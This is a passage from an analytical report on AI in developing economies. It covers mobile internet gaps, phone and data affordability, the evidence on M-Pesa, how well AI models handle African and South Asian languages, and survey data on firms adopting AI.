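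The past decade also suggests that network coverage alone does not bring people online. Africa's coverage gap fell from 41 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2024, while its usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Coverage therefore rose by 32 percentage points, but the share of the population using mobile internet rose by only about 12.

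These figures exaggerate the problem because GSMA counts the whole population, including babies. That is probably why even North America has a usage gap of 18 per cent. About four in ten Africans are under 15. If none of them went online with a phone of their own, the 28 per cent of Africans who do would be 47 per cent of those aged 15 and over. Roughly another 45 per cent of that older group would have a signal but not use it, still several times the share without coverage.

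GSMA's count also leaves out people who borrow a phone or use a computer. *Facts and Figures 2026*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), counts internet use on any device and reports that 32 per cent of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones. ITU's figure for Africa in 2025 was 36 per cent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*.

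### Phones, data and reading

Most people in the usage gap do not own a phone that can go online. In the low- and middle-income countries that GSMA surveyed, the price of a handset was the biggest barrier to mobile internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. TelecomLead reports that 24 per cent of Africans owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56 per cent of people worldwide. Many others have a basic phone for calls and text messages, but ITU estimates that only 57 per cent of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

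At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phones cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76 per cent of a month's income, according to GSMA. A standard mobile data plan costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the median country, but 6.1 per cent in the median least developed country (a United Nations category that overlaps with the low-income group), compared with the usual target of 2 per cent. For the poorest 40 per cent of people in the least developed countries, a plan with 5 gigabytes a month costs about 20 per cent of their income, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025).

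Over time, data can therefore cost more than the phone. A phone that costs 76 per cent of a month's income and lasts three years costs about 2 per cent of income a month. The phone may still be the greater obstacle, because people have to pay for it all at once but can buy data in small amounts. That makes credit important, and the World Bank notes that instalment plans for phones are spreading.

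Demand for AI is now making phones more expensive because data centres and phones both need memory chips. The price of these chips more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 per cent that spring, to at least 3.6 times its 2025 level. GSMA had estimated that almost 1.6 billion people who already have a signal could afford a $30 smartphone, but it considers that price unachievable for now.

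Governments could lower the price of phones by taxing them less. African governments collected about $20 billion in taxes on handsets in 2025, according to GSMA, a trade group whose members would benefit from a cut. The World Bank cites Kenya, where handset purchases more than tripled after the government removed a 16 per cent sales tax. But removing the tax could lower prices by only about 14 per cent, which is unlikely to have tripled sales by itself. Phones were also spreading quickly in much of Africa at the time.

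Cheaper phones would be less useful to people who cannot read. The World Bank estimates that 89 per cent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot understand a simple text. Surveys may overstate the importance of price, since someone who sees little use for the internet will think almost any phone too expensive. Still, the evidence suggests that cheaper phones, cheaper data and better schooling would bring far more Africans online than new masts would.

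Satellite internet mainly helps with coverage, the smaller problem. Nigeria, Rwanda and other countries have opened their markets to providers such as Starlink. The service requires a dish, a power supply and a monthly subscription, so it suits schools, clinics and businesses better than poor families. A newer kind of service links satellites directly to phones. Airtel Africa, a mobile operator, agreed in December 2025 to offer it in 14 countries, starting with text messages and data for a few apps. Customers will need a compatible smartphone, which most people without coverage are unlikely to have.

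### Did fast internet create jobs?

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) provides the best-known evidence on how better connections affect African workers. Undersea cables reached African countries at different times around 2010. Towns already on the inland cable network suddenly had much faster internet, while speeds changed little in places away from it.

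Hjort and Poulsen compared people living within 500 metres of the inland network with people living somewhat further away, before and after an undersea cable arrived. If employment rose from 60 to 65 per cent near the network and from 60 to 61 per cent further away, the estimated effect would be four percentage points, the difference between the two increases. The method accounts for lasting differences between the places and for national booms, but assumes that employment in both places would have changed by the same amount without the cable.

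The study used three sets of surveys covering 12 countries. Fast internet raised the employment rate by 3.1 per cent in South Africa, and by 6.9 and 13.2 per cent in the two multi-country sets. Most of the increase was in higher-skill occupations, but people with less schooling also became more likely to have a job. There was little sign that jobs had simply moved from unconnected places. In some countries more firms opened, and existing ones became more productive or exported more.

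In a comment on the study, the economist David Roodman (2024) found that most of these results did not hold up when he located the survey respondents differently or changed the definition of a connected area. Many of the surveys do not give exact locations. The Demographic and Health Surveys, for example, shift each village's coordinates by up to several kilometres to protect privacy, so researchers cannot reliably tell who lives within 500 metres of a cable. Roodman also saw no clear technical reason for the 500-metre limit, since a connection can extend much further.

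The location problem would not necessarily create a false effect. Random errors usually make a real difference harder to see, because they mix connected and unconnected people. But if the result depends on one way of drawing the boundary, it could be due to chance. It is still plausible that fast internet created skilled jobs, but the study is not reliable enough to show how many. It also covers years before chatbots existed, when the main benefits were probably email, websites and easier contact with customers.

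### How M-Pesa skipped the banks

Mobile money in Kenya is the most famous example of leapfrogging, which means going straight to a newer technology without first having an older one or some other missing input. When the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in 2007, few Kenyans had a landline and most had no bank account. A worker in Nairobi could give cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credited her M-Pesa account. She could then send the money home through a menu on her phone, and her mother could collect it as cash from an agent in the village. The service worked on basic phones without the internet.

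M-Pesa, which lets people send money cheaply by phone, helped families through bad times. Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, found that households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7 per cent after a shock such as illness or a failed harvest. Households that used it had no clear drop in consumption, partly because friends and relatives sent them money.

In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of Kenya's total, out of poverty. They compared the 2014 living conditions of households that had gained many nearby agents in the service's early years with those of households that had gained few. The gains were larger for households headed by women. Suri and Jack also estimated that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business.

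Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) disputed these findings in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* They argued that Suri and Jack had ignored how often small businesses fail or take customers from one another, and how many Kenyans had fallen into debt through their phones. They also objected that much of Safaricom's profit went to foreign shareholders.

The objection about debt is important because Suri and Jack measured poverty by consumption. A family that borrows to buy food looks better off until it has to repay, and M-Pesa users could take out loans on their phones from late 2012. The objection about competition is only partly convincing. If a new shop takes customers from another in the same neighbourhood, the second owner's lower consumption should also appear in the survey. But losses in neighbourhoods with fewer agents would make M-Pesa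 look more beneficial, because those neighbourhoods are the comparison group.

Another difficulty is that agents choose where to work. If they chose neighbourhoods they expected to prosper, those places might have done better even without M-Pesa. Suri and Jack argued that the early spread of agents had little to do with households' prospects, but they could not assign agents at random. M-Pesa probably did reduce poverty somewhat, though the estimate of 194,000 is much less certain than it looks. Even if it is right, M-Pesa, one of the most successful technologies in Africa, moved one household in fifty above the poverty line.

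### What M-Pesa still needed

M-Pesa replaced bank branches but depended on other complements. The most important were agents, because an account is of little use to someone who cannot turn cash into electronic credit and back. By the mid-2010s Kenya had more than 100,000 agents. Safaricom could recruit many of them from the shops that already sold its airtime, but it had to build a system to keep them supplied with enough cash and credit to serve customers.

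Safaricom's dominance also helped. Most Kenyans with a mobile phone were already its customers, so senders and recipients were usually on the same network. But a company with few rivals can charge higher fees.

The third complement was a permissive regulator. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom operate M-Pesa without a banking licence, as long as customers' money stayed in a trust account at a bank. Nigeria's central bank for years kept phone companies from running mobile money themselves. In South Africa, where more people already had bank accounts and phone companies had to partner with a bank, Vodacom closed its version of M-Pesa in 2016. All three countries had the technology, but it succeeded on a large scale only where the complements were in place and the older alternative was weak.

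### Can AI do the same?

AI shares some of M-Pesa's advantages. A short written answer uses very little data, and a chatbot could let people skip libraries, websites and perhaps some visits to experts. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren et al., 2025) studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent about 40,000 questions to an AI chatbot over 17 months. When the researchers entered the same questions into Google, loading an average search result used about 3,100 times as much data as the chatbot's answer. The data for a thousand search results cost $2.41, while a thousand AI answers cost $0.30 in total. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from AI, rated the AI answers as more relevant, helpful and correct than the search results.

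The saving is large in relative terms, but a teacher who replaced 100 web pages with 100 AI answers would save only about 21 cents. The AI's better answers may matter more than the saving, especially as only 2 per cent of the search results contained material from Sierra Leone. These teachers already had phones that could run a messaging app, so the study does not show that AI can reach people without such phones.

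Unlike a money transfer, advice is useful only if someone can understand it, judge it and act on it. M-Pesa's agents could also help customers who struggled with the menu, and AI services may need similar helpers. For example, an agricultural adviser with one smartphone could serve a whole village by putting farmers' questions to a chatbot and explaining the answers.

### AI on a cheap phone, or no smartphone at all

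Small AI, the World Bank's term for cheap and narrow tools, can run on the phone itself, without a connection. The main limit is memory. A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and engineers can compress each to about half a byte with some loss of quality. At that size, a model with 2 billion parameters needs about 1 gigabyte of memory, and one with 70 billion needs about 35. Many cheap smartphones have only 2 to 4 gigabytes, and the phone needs part of that for other things. Downloading the smaller model would use a fifth of a 5-gigabyte data plan, though a shop or school could copy it onto phones without using mobile data.

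Small language models store less information and make more mistakes than the large ones in data centres, so they are better suited to limited jobs such as translating short phrases or answering questions from a stored manual. Tools built for one task can be smaller still. PlantVillage Nuru, an app that works offline, checks photographs of cassava leaves for signs of disease. Mrisho and colleagues (2020) found that it identified symptoms correctly 65 per cent of the time from a single leaf, compared with 40 to 58 per cent for agricultural advisers and 18 to 31 per cent for farmers.

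That result supports the substitute hypothesis, because the app performed better than the experts whom farmers struggle to reach. But the diseases in the test were viral and have no cure, so a farmer who gets the right diagnosis still has to pull up infected plants and replace them with healthy cuttings. A more accurate app will not save the crop if nobody nearby sells clean cuttings.

People with basic phones cannot run such an app, but they can reach a large model by calling it. Software in a data centre turns the caller's speech into text, passes it to the model and reads out the answer. OpenAI opened a telephone line to ChatGPT in December 2024, at first only for callers in the United States. Callers don't need a data plan or the ability to read, so such services could help many people in the usage gap. However, someone has to pay for the minutes, and the software has to work in the caller's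 language.

Text messages are cheaper to carry but awkward for long answers. A 300-word answer takes about 12 standard messages. A message in Amharic holds fewer than half as many characters because the script takes more space. A text service is therefore better for a market price or a reminder to take medicine than for an explanation of algebra.

These methods could bring simple advice to people who are now excluded, but some uses still need a good connection. An hour of medium-quality video uses about 0.7 gigabytes. The average mobile subscription in low-income countries carries 3.4 gigabytes of traffic a month, according to ITU, equivalent to about five hours of such video. In high-income countries the average is 20 gigabytes, and many people also have fixed broadband at home. Live video help, such as showing an AI system a broken pump and getting instructions while repairing it, will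 remain expensive for most people in poor countries.

Long-running agents do most of their work in a data centre, so they need less bandwidth than one might expect. A trader could ask an agent by phone to check her accounts and then hang up. But the agent would need digital copies of her records, and sending 500 photographed invoices of 2 megabytes each would use a gigabyte of data. She would also have to check the finished accounts, which is hard on a small screen and impossible over a voice call. This kind of work is still difficult without a computer and a steady connection.

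## Languages that AI models handle badly

Someone with a good phone and a steady connection can still get poor answers from a chatbot if she asks in a language it handles badly. Most people in Niger speak Hausa or Zarma at home, and AI models handle both less well than French, which mainly educated people there know. How much this limits the gains from AI depends on how large the difference in quality is, how fast it is shrinking, and how many people can switch to a language that models handle better.

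### Training text, tests and tokens

Models learn a language mostly from text on the web. As Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, nearly half of web content is in English, the first language of only about 5 per cent of people. Other major languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, have roughly a tenth as much text as English. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text or speech for models to learn from.

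Models can partly make up for a shortage of text in a language by using what they learned from other languages. For example, they can learn chemistry from English text and explain it in Swahili once they have learned enough Swahili. But with too little text in a language, they make more grammatical mistakes and miss local knowledge that nobody has written down in English.

Developers also need exams to find a model's mistakes, and they need people they can pay to compare its answers so that they can train it to give better ones. Exams and comparisons are both scarce in small languages. MMMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, covers 14 languages besides English, and only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, come from sub-Saharan Africa.

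Small languages can also cost more to process. Before a model reads a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers choose the list of tokens from the text they have, so a common English word usually gets its own token, while a Yoruba word may break into several. AI companies charge businesses by the token, and a model can work with only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window, so a text that splits into more tokens costs more and leaves less room for other text.

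If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, a request that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes 3,000, and a 500-token answer takes 1,500. At $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the exchange costs 0.75 cents in English and 2.25 cents in the other language. The answer also takes three times as long to write. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, but only the equivalent of 35,000 English words in the other language.

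*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured these differences for 20 African languages. The table shows how many tokens per word some of them need relative to English.

| Language or script | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yoruba | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Amharic | 9.7 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Text in the N'Ko script | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

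Languages differ in how much meaning they fit into a word, so these ratios are only a rough guide to cost. If 14 Amharic words carry the meaning of 20 English ones, the true ratio for GPT-5 is about 5, not 7.4. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, avoided this problem by comparing whole passages, though they used only 120 short texts about programming. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Yoruba needed 2.4 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 2.1, Hindi 1.7 and Bengali 1.6. With two older open models, which people can download and run themselves, Yoruba needed more than 3 times as many, and the three South Asian languages needed 4.4 to 6.6 times as many. Running such a model offline avoids the fee but makes it slower and reduces how much text it can handle at once.

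The extra cost matters little to someone using a free chatbot. Even at three times the price, the AI answers for teachers in Sierra Leone would cost much less than the data needed to load the same number of search results. The extra cost matters more to local companies that build AI services. Somide estimates that a service handling a million long requests a month through GPT-5 would pay $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The same Amharic service would pay about $50,000 with Gemma 4, which has a lower price per token and a better tokenizer. A company can avoid most of the penalty in Amharic by choosing another model, but none of the models in the table would help much with N'Ko.

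Across 15 languages, Somide found no clear relationship between the number of tokens needed to process a language and how well an older model, GPT-4o, did on three tests. The model averaged 59 per cent in Amharic, which needed the most tokens, and 37 per cent in Wolof, which needed some of the fewest. Wolof uses the Latin alphabet, which tokenizers handle well, but the training data probably included very little Wolof text.

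### How well models do in African and South Asian languages

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for seven tasks in 14 African languages. On average, all the models did better in English than in the African languages. In the simplest kind of task, deciding what a text is about, Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating from English or French into African languages was much harder. A model may therefore correctly interpret a farmer's question in Kinyarwanda but answer in clumsy or misleading Kinyarwanda.

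Gemini 2.0 dates from around the start of 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that scores were already rising quickly by August of that year. On translated exam questions, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering scored about 90 per cent in Hindi, 89 in Bengali, 88 in Swahili and 81 in Yoruba, compared with 91 in Spanish. The faster version, which is cheaper to run, scored about 66 per cent in Yoruba and 88 in Spanish, a gap of 22 points compared with 10 for the slower version. These scores are also out of date now, but the wider gap may last for people in poor countries, because they are more likely to rely on cheap or free models.

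Exam scores also overstate how well models handle a language, because many questions have one right answer that a model could work out in English. The exams don't test whether it can explain a loan agreement in natural Bengali.

When models were worse, many people seem to have switched to English. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations between regular users and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in mid-2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the share of the population who know it. African languages hardly appeared. Most languages were rare in the conversations unless models scored at least about 65 per cent on a set of exam questions in that language, and the average score for African languages was 41 per cent.

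Copilot's early users in these countries may also have been the people who knew English best. Either way, poor performance in local languages hinders a bilingual lawyer in Nairobi less than it hinders a farmer who speaks only Luo.

### Microsoft's comparison of countries

To estimate how much language reduces AI use, Misra and colleagues sorted languages into three groups, based on how much text a large web collection contains in each language and how well models perform in it. They classed English, Spanish and Japanese as high-resource, Hindi, Bengali and Korean as mid-resource, and Chichewa and Guarani as low-resource. They labelled each country by its dominant language and used Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 economies to compare countries where that language is low-resource with all the others.

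In 2025, 9.9 per cent of working-age people in low-resource countries used AI, compared with 21.3 per cent elsewhere. Low-resource countries also have lower incomes per person and less electricity and internet access, so the researchers adjusted for these differences and for the age of the population. They also gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled low-resource ones.

| Share of people using AI in 2025, per cent | Low-resource countries | Comparison | Ratio |
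|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 9.9 | 21.3 | 2.2 |
| After adjustment | 10.0 | 12.1 | 1.2 |

The first result compares Ethiopia with all the other countries, including France. The second estimates how many people in a country like Ethiopia would use AI if its main language had more text but its income and infrastructure stayed the same. The gap shrinks from 11.4 points to 2.1, so differences in income, infrastructure and age account for about four-fifths of it. Misra and colleagues describe the remaining gap as about 20 per cent, meaning that use would be about a fifth higher without the language disadvantage.

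The estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but for two of them the margin of error just included zero. Few comparison countries resemble the low-resource ones, so after weighting, the comparison group provides only as much information as about 21 countries would.

The researchers could have overestimated the importance of language because they did not account for literacy, schooling, the share of office jobs or the quality of government, all of which could affect AI use. For example, if countries that teach mainly in a low-resource language have fewer graduates, the estimated effect of language could include some of the effect of schooling. These countries may also differ from others in their history and trade.

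Other problems could hide part of the effect of language. People may stay offline because they find little in their own language, and controlling for internet access removes that part of the effect from the estimate. The study also gives each country a single label, which is crude. It counts Benin and Chad as high-resource, even though many people there don't speak French, while it counts Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource. Benin and Burkina Faso also share one of Microsoft's regional averages, so comparing them would show no effect of language even if the true effect were large.

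Poor language support probably reduces the number of AI users modestly, and by much less than the raw figures suggest. It could have a larger effect on how much people gain from AI. A student who uses a chatbot in her third language counts as a user even if she misunderstands half of the answers.

### Would economic growth be enough?

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They found that the availability of AI tools for a language was linked to its speakers' income but did not simply follow it, so economic growth alone may not solve the problem.

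Across the languages, measures of AI resources, such as web text and datasets, formed one cluster, while internet use, education and the Human Development Index formed another. Occhini and colleagues conclude that technological and social readiness develop partly independently. Even so, both sets of measures helped to predict how many models a language had, and by similar amounts.

The number of models for a language is only weakly related to its number of speakers. Among languages with at least one model, those with twice as many speakers had only about 24 per cent more models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had 10 models. Institutions seem to matter as well as wealth. Minority languages in Europe often have official support, schools and archives. Most of the roughly 116 best-served languages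 are official languages somewhere, and beyond that group the number of models falls more steeply. Even in the United States and Australia, most Indigenous languages are poorly served.

Occhini and colleagues found that inequality between languages in the number of models was growing fast, with English gaining up to 50,000 a year while some of the least-served languages gained about four. They acknowledge that model counts are a poor measure of quality. The counts are a better guide to where developers put their effort than to what speakers can use. Most of the extra English models probably add little to what English speakers can already do, while a single good multilingual model could greatly improve what is available in Igbo.

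### Did better Japanese and Korean bring more users?

AI use in Japan rose from 16.7 per cent of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 22.5 per cent in early 2026, and Microsoft gives AI models' improved Japanese as one of the main reasons. Use in South Korea rose from 25.9 to 37.1 per cent over the same period, which Microsoft attributes partly to the models' improved Korean.

The models have improved. On a common set of exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 50 per cent in Japanese and 70 in English in 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent in Japanese and 85 in English on a harder version. According to Microsoft, three successive models scored 16, 75 and 100 on South Korea's university entrance exam.

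AI use was growing everywhere, however, including in countries whose languages models already handled well.

| Country | Main language | Growth in AI use, first half of 2025 to early 2026, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Korean | 43 |
| Japan | Japanese | 34 |
| El Salvador | Spanish | 26 |
| Russia | Russian | 25 |
| Bangladesh | Bengali | 20 |
| United States | English | 19 |
| World | | 18 |
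| Nepal | Nepali | 15 |

If use had grown at the world rate, it would have risen by 4.6 points instead of 11.2 in South Korea, and by 3 points instead of 5.8 in Japan. Models' better language skills could therefore explain at most about three-fifths of the Korean rise and half of the Japanese one, unless they also drove growth elsewhere. Use in El Salvador grew by 26 per cent, well above the world rate, without any recent breakthrough in how well models handle its main language.

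The timing gives this explanation mixed support. Microsoft treats GPT-4o as the turning point for Korean speakers and dates its release to all users to April 2025. But OpenAI had begun offering GPT-4o to free users, with limits, in May 2024, and Korean use did not take off then. The Studio Ghibli cartoon craze brought in millions of Koreans in spring 2025. It cannot directly explain why use kept rising into 2026, though some people who came for the cartoons may have stayed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits the later growth better.

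South Korea's government also set up a national AI strategy committee in September 2025 and expanded AI education. A new committee rarely changes people's habits within months, but using AI in schools and public services could. Japan also had new national policies and more room to catch up. Its AI use in early 2025 was well below Germany's 26.5 per cent, although both countries are rich and well connected.

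Models' better language skills probably contributed in both countries, but the evidence isn't enough to tell how much. Both countries also had reliable power, fast internet and many office workers. If language was the main obstacle there, removing it would bring quick gains. In Niger, models that handle Hausa better might attract few new users until more people have phones and data.

Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare Amharic and English speakers in the same Ethiopian cities before and after a release that greatly improved a model's Amharic but not its English. Both groups would have the same power cuts, prices and government, so a faster rise among Amharic speakers would be good evidence that language had held them back.

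### Speech for people who cannot read

A Hausa speaker who cannot read the language gains nothing from a model that writes it better. A model she can talk to could help her, and speech also suits languages that people speak every day but seldom write. UNESCO figures cited by Occhini and colleagues suggest that 40 per cent of people lack access to education in a language they speak or understand.

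A voice service can fail at any of three steps: recognising the question, answering it and reading the answer aloud. The success rates of these steps multiply, as in Kremer's model, so several moderate weaknesses produce a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that in a language AI handles badly, the software gets the meaning of a question right 85 per cent of the time, the model then gives a good answer 80 per cent of the time, and the listener understands the artificial voice 95 per cent of the time. All three steps succeed in about 65 per cent of cases. If the figures for English were 98, 95 and 99 per cent, all three would succeed in about 92 per cent.

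Speech recognition now covers far more languages than good chatbots do. In 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a free set of models for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that the models got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong in 78 per cent of those languages. But at a 10 per cent error rate, as many as four in ten five-letter words could contain a mistake. A language model can often guess the intended word from the rest of the sentence, but it may not be able to recover a dose or the name of a medicine.

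Many recordings in small languages come from people reading religious texts aloud in quiet rooms. A trader who calls a voice service from a noisy market and mixes Wolof with French is much harder for the software to understand. Developers need recordings of ordinary conversation, which cost money to collect and transcribe.

### Big models, adapted models and local ones

The companies behind the leading models can improve how their models handle many languages at once, and countries where those languages are spoken benefit without paying for the training. Vocabulary size seems to matter as much as a multilingual focus. Somide found that Gemma 4 and Llama 4, both general-purpose models, needed fewer tokens for African languages on average than BLOOM and Aya Expanse, which their developers designed to be multilingual. But the companies choose which languages to work on, and they are unlikely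 to start with a language that has few paying customers.

A second approach is to take an open model and train it further on local text. SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from the government-backed programme AI Singapore. Its first versions were trained from scratch, but later ones build on open models such as Llama and Gemma, so they start with most of those models' capabilities. Adapting a model costs much less than training one from scratch, although the adapted model usually keeps the original tokenizer and its extra costs.

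Adapting a model to a language does not always help it with a new task. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested AfriqueLLM, a set of open models with extra training on African languages, as tutors for English speakers learning those languages. The results were disappointing, and the researchers attribute this partly to training data that did not match the task.

Training from scratch gives developers the most control. The South African company Lelapa AI built InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, for five African languages. A compressed version would need about 0.2 gigabytes of memory and could run on almost any smartphone. The Indian company Sarvam built a model with 2 billion parameters for ten Indian languages and gave it a tokenizer that splits their words into far fewer pieces. Like other small models, both suit narrow tasks better than open-ended advice.

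Most governments would probably make the best use of a limited budget by paying for text, recordings and tests that any developer can use. A national model can fall behind within a year, but a thousand hours of transcribed Hausa speech will still be useful for training the next one. Building a local model makes more sense when it has to work offline, handle sensitive records or serve a language that large companies ignore.

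### Will small languages catch up?

There is a good case that much of the shortfall will close by itself. Models reached near-equal scores in Japanese and Korean within about two years, and by 2025 Swahili was not far behind Spanish. Newer tokenizers have cut the extra cost of Amharic by about three-quarters. Falling prices also make the remaining extra cost matter less. After a two-thirds price cut, a service that needs three times as many tokens as it would in English costs what the English service did before the cut.

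Misra and colleagues disagree, arguing that better training data is the only solution and that no technical workaround exists. That seems too strong, because GPT-5's reasoning version did much better in Yoruba than the faster version. But Misra and colleagues also found no clear sign that the gap in AI use between low-resource countries and others narrowed between 2024 and 2025. Japanese is a misleading precedent for these languages because it has an enormous amount of text and a rich market.

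Hausa, Amharic and Bengali each have tens of millions of speakers or more, as well as newspapers and broadcasters, so ordinary commercial progress may soon make AI good enough in these languages for most everyday uses. Languages with a few hundred thousand speakers and little writing will probably stay behind unless somebody pays to record them. Many of their speakers can use a larger language instead. Those who speak no larger language tend to be older, rural and less educated, so the poorest people could gain least even in a country whose main language AI handles well.

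## Firms in seven countries and an experiment in Kenya

Infrastructure and language do not seem to be the only limits on how much firms use AI and gain from it. Some firms in poorer countries already have steady power, a good connection and staff who write English or Spanish well, yet surveys suggest that many of them use AI less than American firms do. An experiment in Kenya also found that the same AI adviser helped some businesses and harmed others.

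### AI use by formal firms

In 2026 the World Bank asked 3,813 firms in six developing countries about their use of AI: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. It also asked 392 firms in the United States the same questions. The Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption covers only formal firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services.

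| Share of firms, per cent | United States | Six developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 workers: use chatbots | 24 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 5–19 workers: use agents or automated workflows | 14 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 20 or more workers: use chatbots | 51 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 20 or more workers: use agents or automated workflows | 42 | 14 | 3.0 |

Small firms differ little between the two groups. If about half of the American firms were small, the margin of error on the 24 per cent for small American firms would be around six points, almost as large as the gap. The difference among larger firms is far too big to be due to chance, and it is largest for agents and automation.

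A lack of basic digital tools does not explain this. On a World Bank measure that combines having a website, a messaging app and office software such as spreadsheets, the six countries were only 3 points behind the United States among small firms and 6 points behind among larger ones. The gaps were 9 and 24 points for any use of AI, and 13 and 48 points on an index of how advanced that use was. The measure of basic tools could miss some infrastructure problems, since a firm with a messaging app can still have frequent power cuts.

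The type of work probably matters more, since fewer jobs in poorer countries suit AI. In the six countries, only about three in ten workers used a computer every day, even in the larger firms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the mix of workers and firms also accounts for an important share of the gap in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, even though both are rich.

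Agents also need digital records, and Björkegren describes poorer countries as less "digitally legible" because their firms, clinics and markets keep fewer such records. Chatbots depend less on them. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that kept mainly handwritten records used AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone.

That is higher than the rate for Thai firms as a whole, although Thailand is richer and has a much better electricity supply. In Thailand, 12 per cent of firms use AI, compared with 43 per cent in America, according to bangkokbiznews' *เวิลด์แบงก์ชี้ ‘AI ไม่ต้องใหญ่ ชู ‘Small AI’ ปลดล็อกเศรษฐกิจไทย* (2026). The figure for India is 23 per cent, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Language may partly explain why the Thai rate is lower than the Nigerian one, since many Nigerian managers work in English.

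Bangkokbiznews reports that 80 per cent of Thai firms do not expect AI to make them more productive, and some of the rest already use it. Cheaper software or faster internet would probably persuade few of the doubtful firms to adopt it, unless cost or slow connections are why they expect so little. They may be right if their work is mostly manual and wages are low, but they may also be underestimating AI, because a manager who has never reorganised work around new software will find it hard to judge what AI could do.

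### Which firms adopt it

The World Bank compared adopters with other firms in the six developing countries, accounting for country and industry. Firms with above-median management practices, such as setting targets and tracking results, were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. Exporters and firms that had recently introduced a new product or process were also more likely to use AI, and to use it in advanced ways. The World Bank also checked whether having a bank account or a loan predicted adoption, but does not list either among the traits that did.

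More productive firms were also slightly more likely to use AI. The World Bank says that a 1 per cent rise in labour productivity is associated with a 1.2 per cent rise in the likelihood of adoption, but its published coefficient implies a much weaker relationship. By that coefficient, a firm twice as productive as another would be only about one percentage point more likely to use AI.

Firm size could partly explain the result for management. Larger firms tend to be more formally managed and to use more AI, and the comparison did not account for the number of workers. It also tested each trait separately, so it cannot show whether management still matters among firms that export or innovate to the same degree.

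Some of these traits are less common in poorer countries. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *World Bank survey finds a wide gap in business innovation across economies* that 16 per cent of firms in low- and lower-middle-income economies had introduced a new product or process in the previous three years, a smaller share than in high-income economies.

By contrast, about 40 per cent of firms backed by private equity or venture capital used AI in a June 2025 survey by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. The survey covered more than 2,200 firms in over 85 countries. In a later IFC survey of 1,666 such firms, the share was 71 per cent, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*. The two samples differ, so the true increase may be smaller. Most of the adopters were still experimenting or using AI in limited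 ways.

By this measure, the best-supported firms in emerging markets have caught up with firms in rich countries. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. But nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Part of the delay may be a J-curve, in which firms spend on reorganising before they see the benefits. The World Bank also cites a study of 12,000 European firms in which AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average, a gain an executive could easily miss.

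At least some firms can be taught how to use AI. In Czechia, a programme that combined training, meetings with other firms and a chance to try AI tools raised adoption by 26 per cent. In an experiment with start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, telling founders about other firms' successful uses of AI raised adoption by 44 per cent and almost doubled revenue. The participants were already in an accelerator, a programme for promising young companies, so an ordinary workshop or shop is unlikely to gain as much.

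### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

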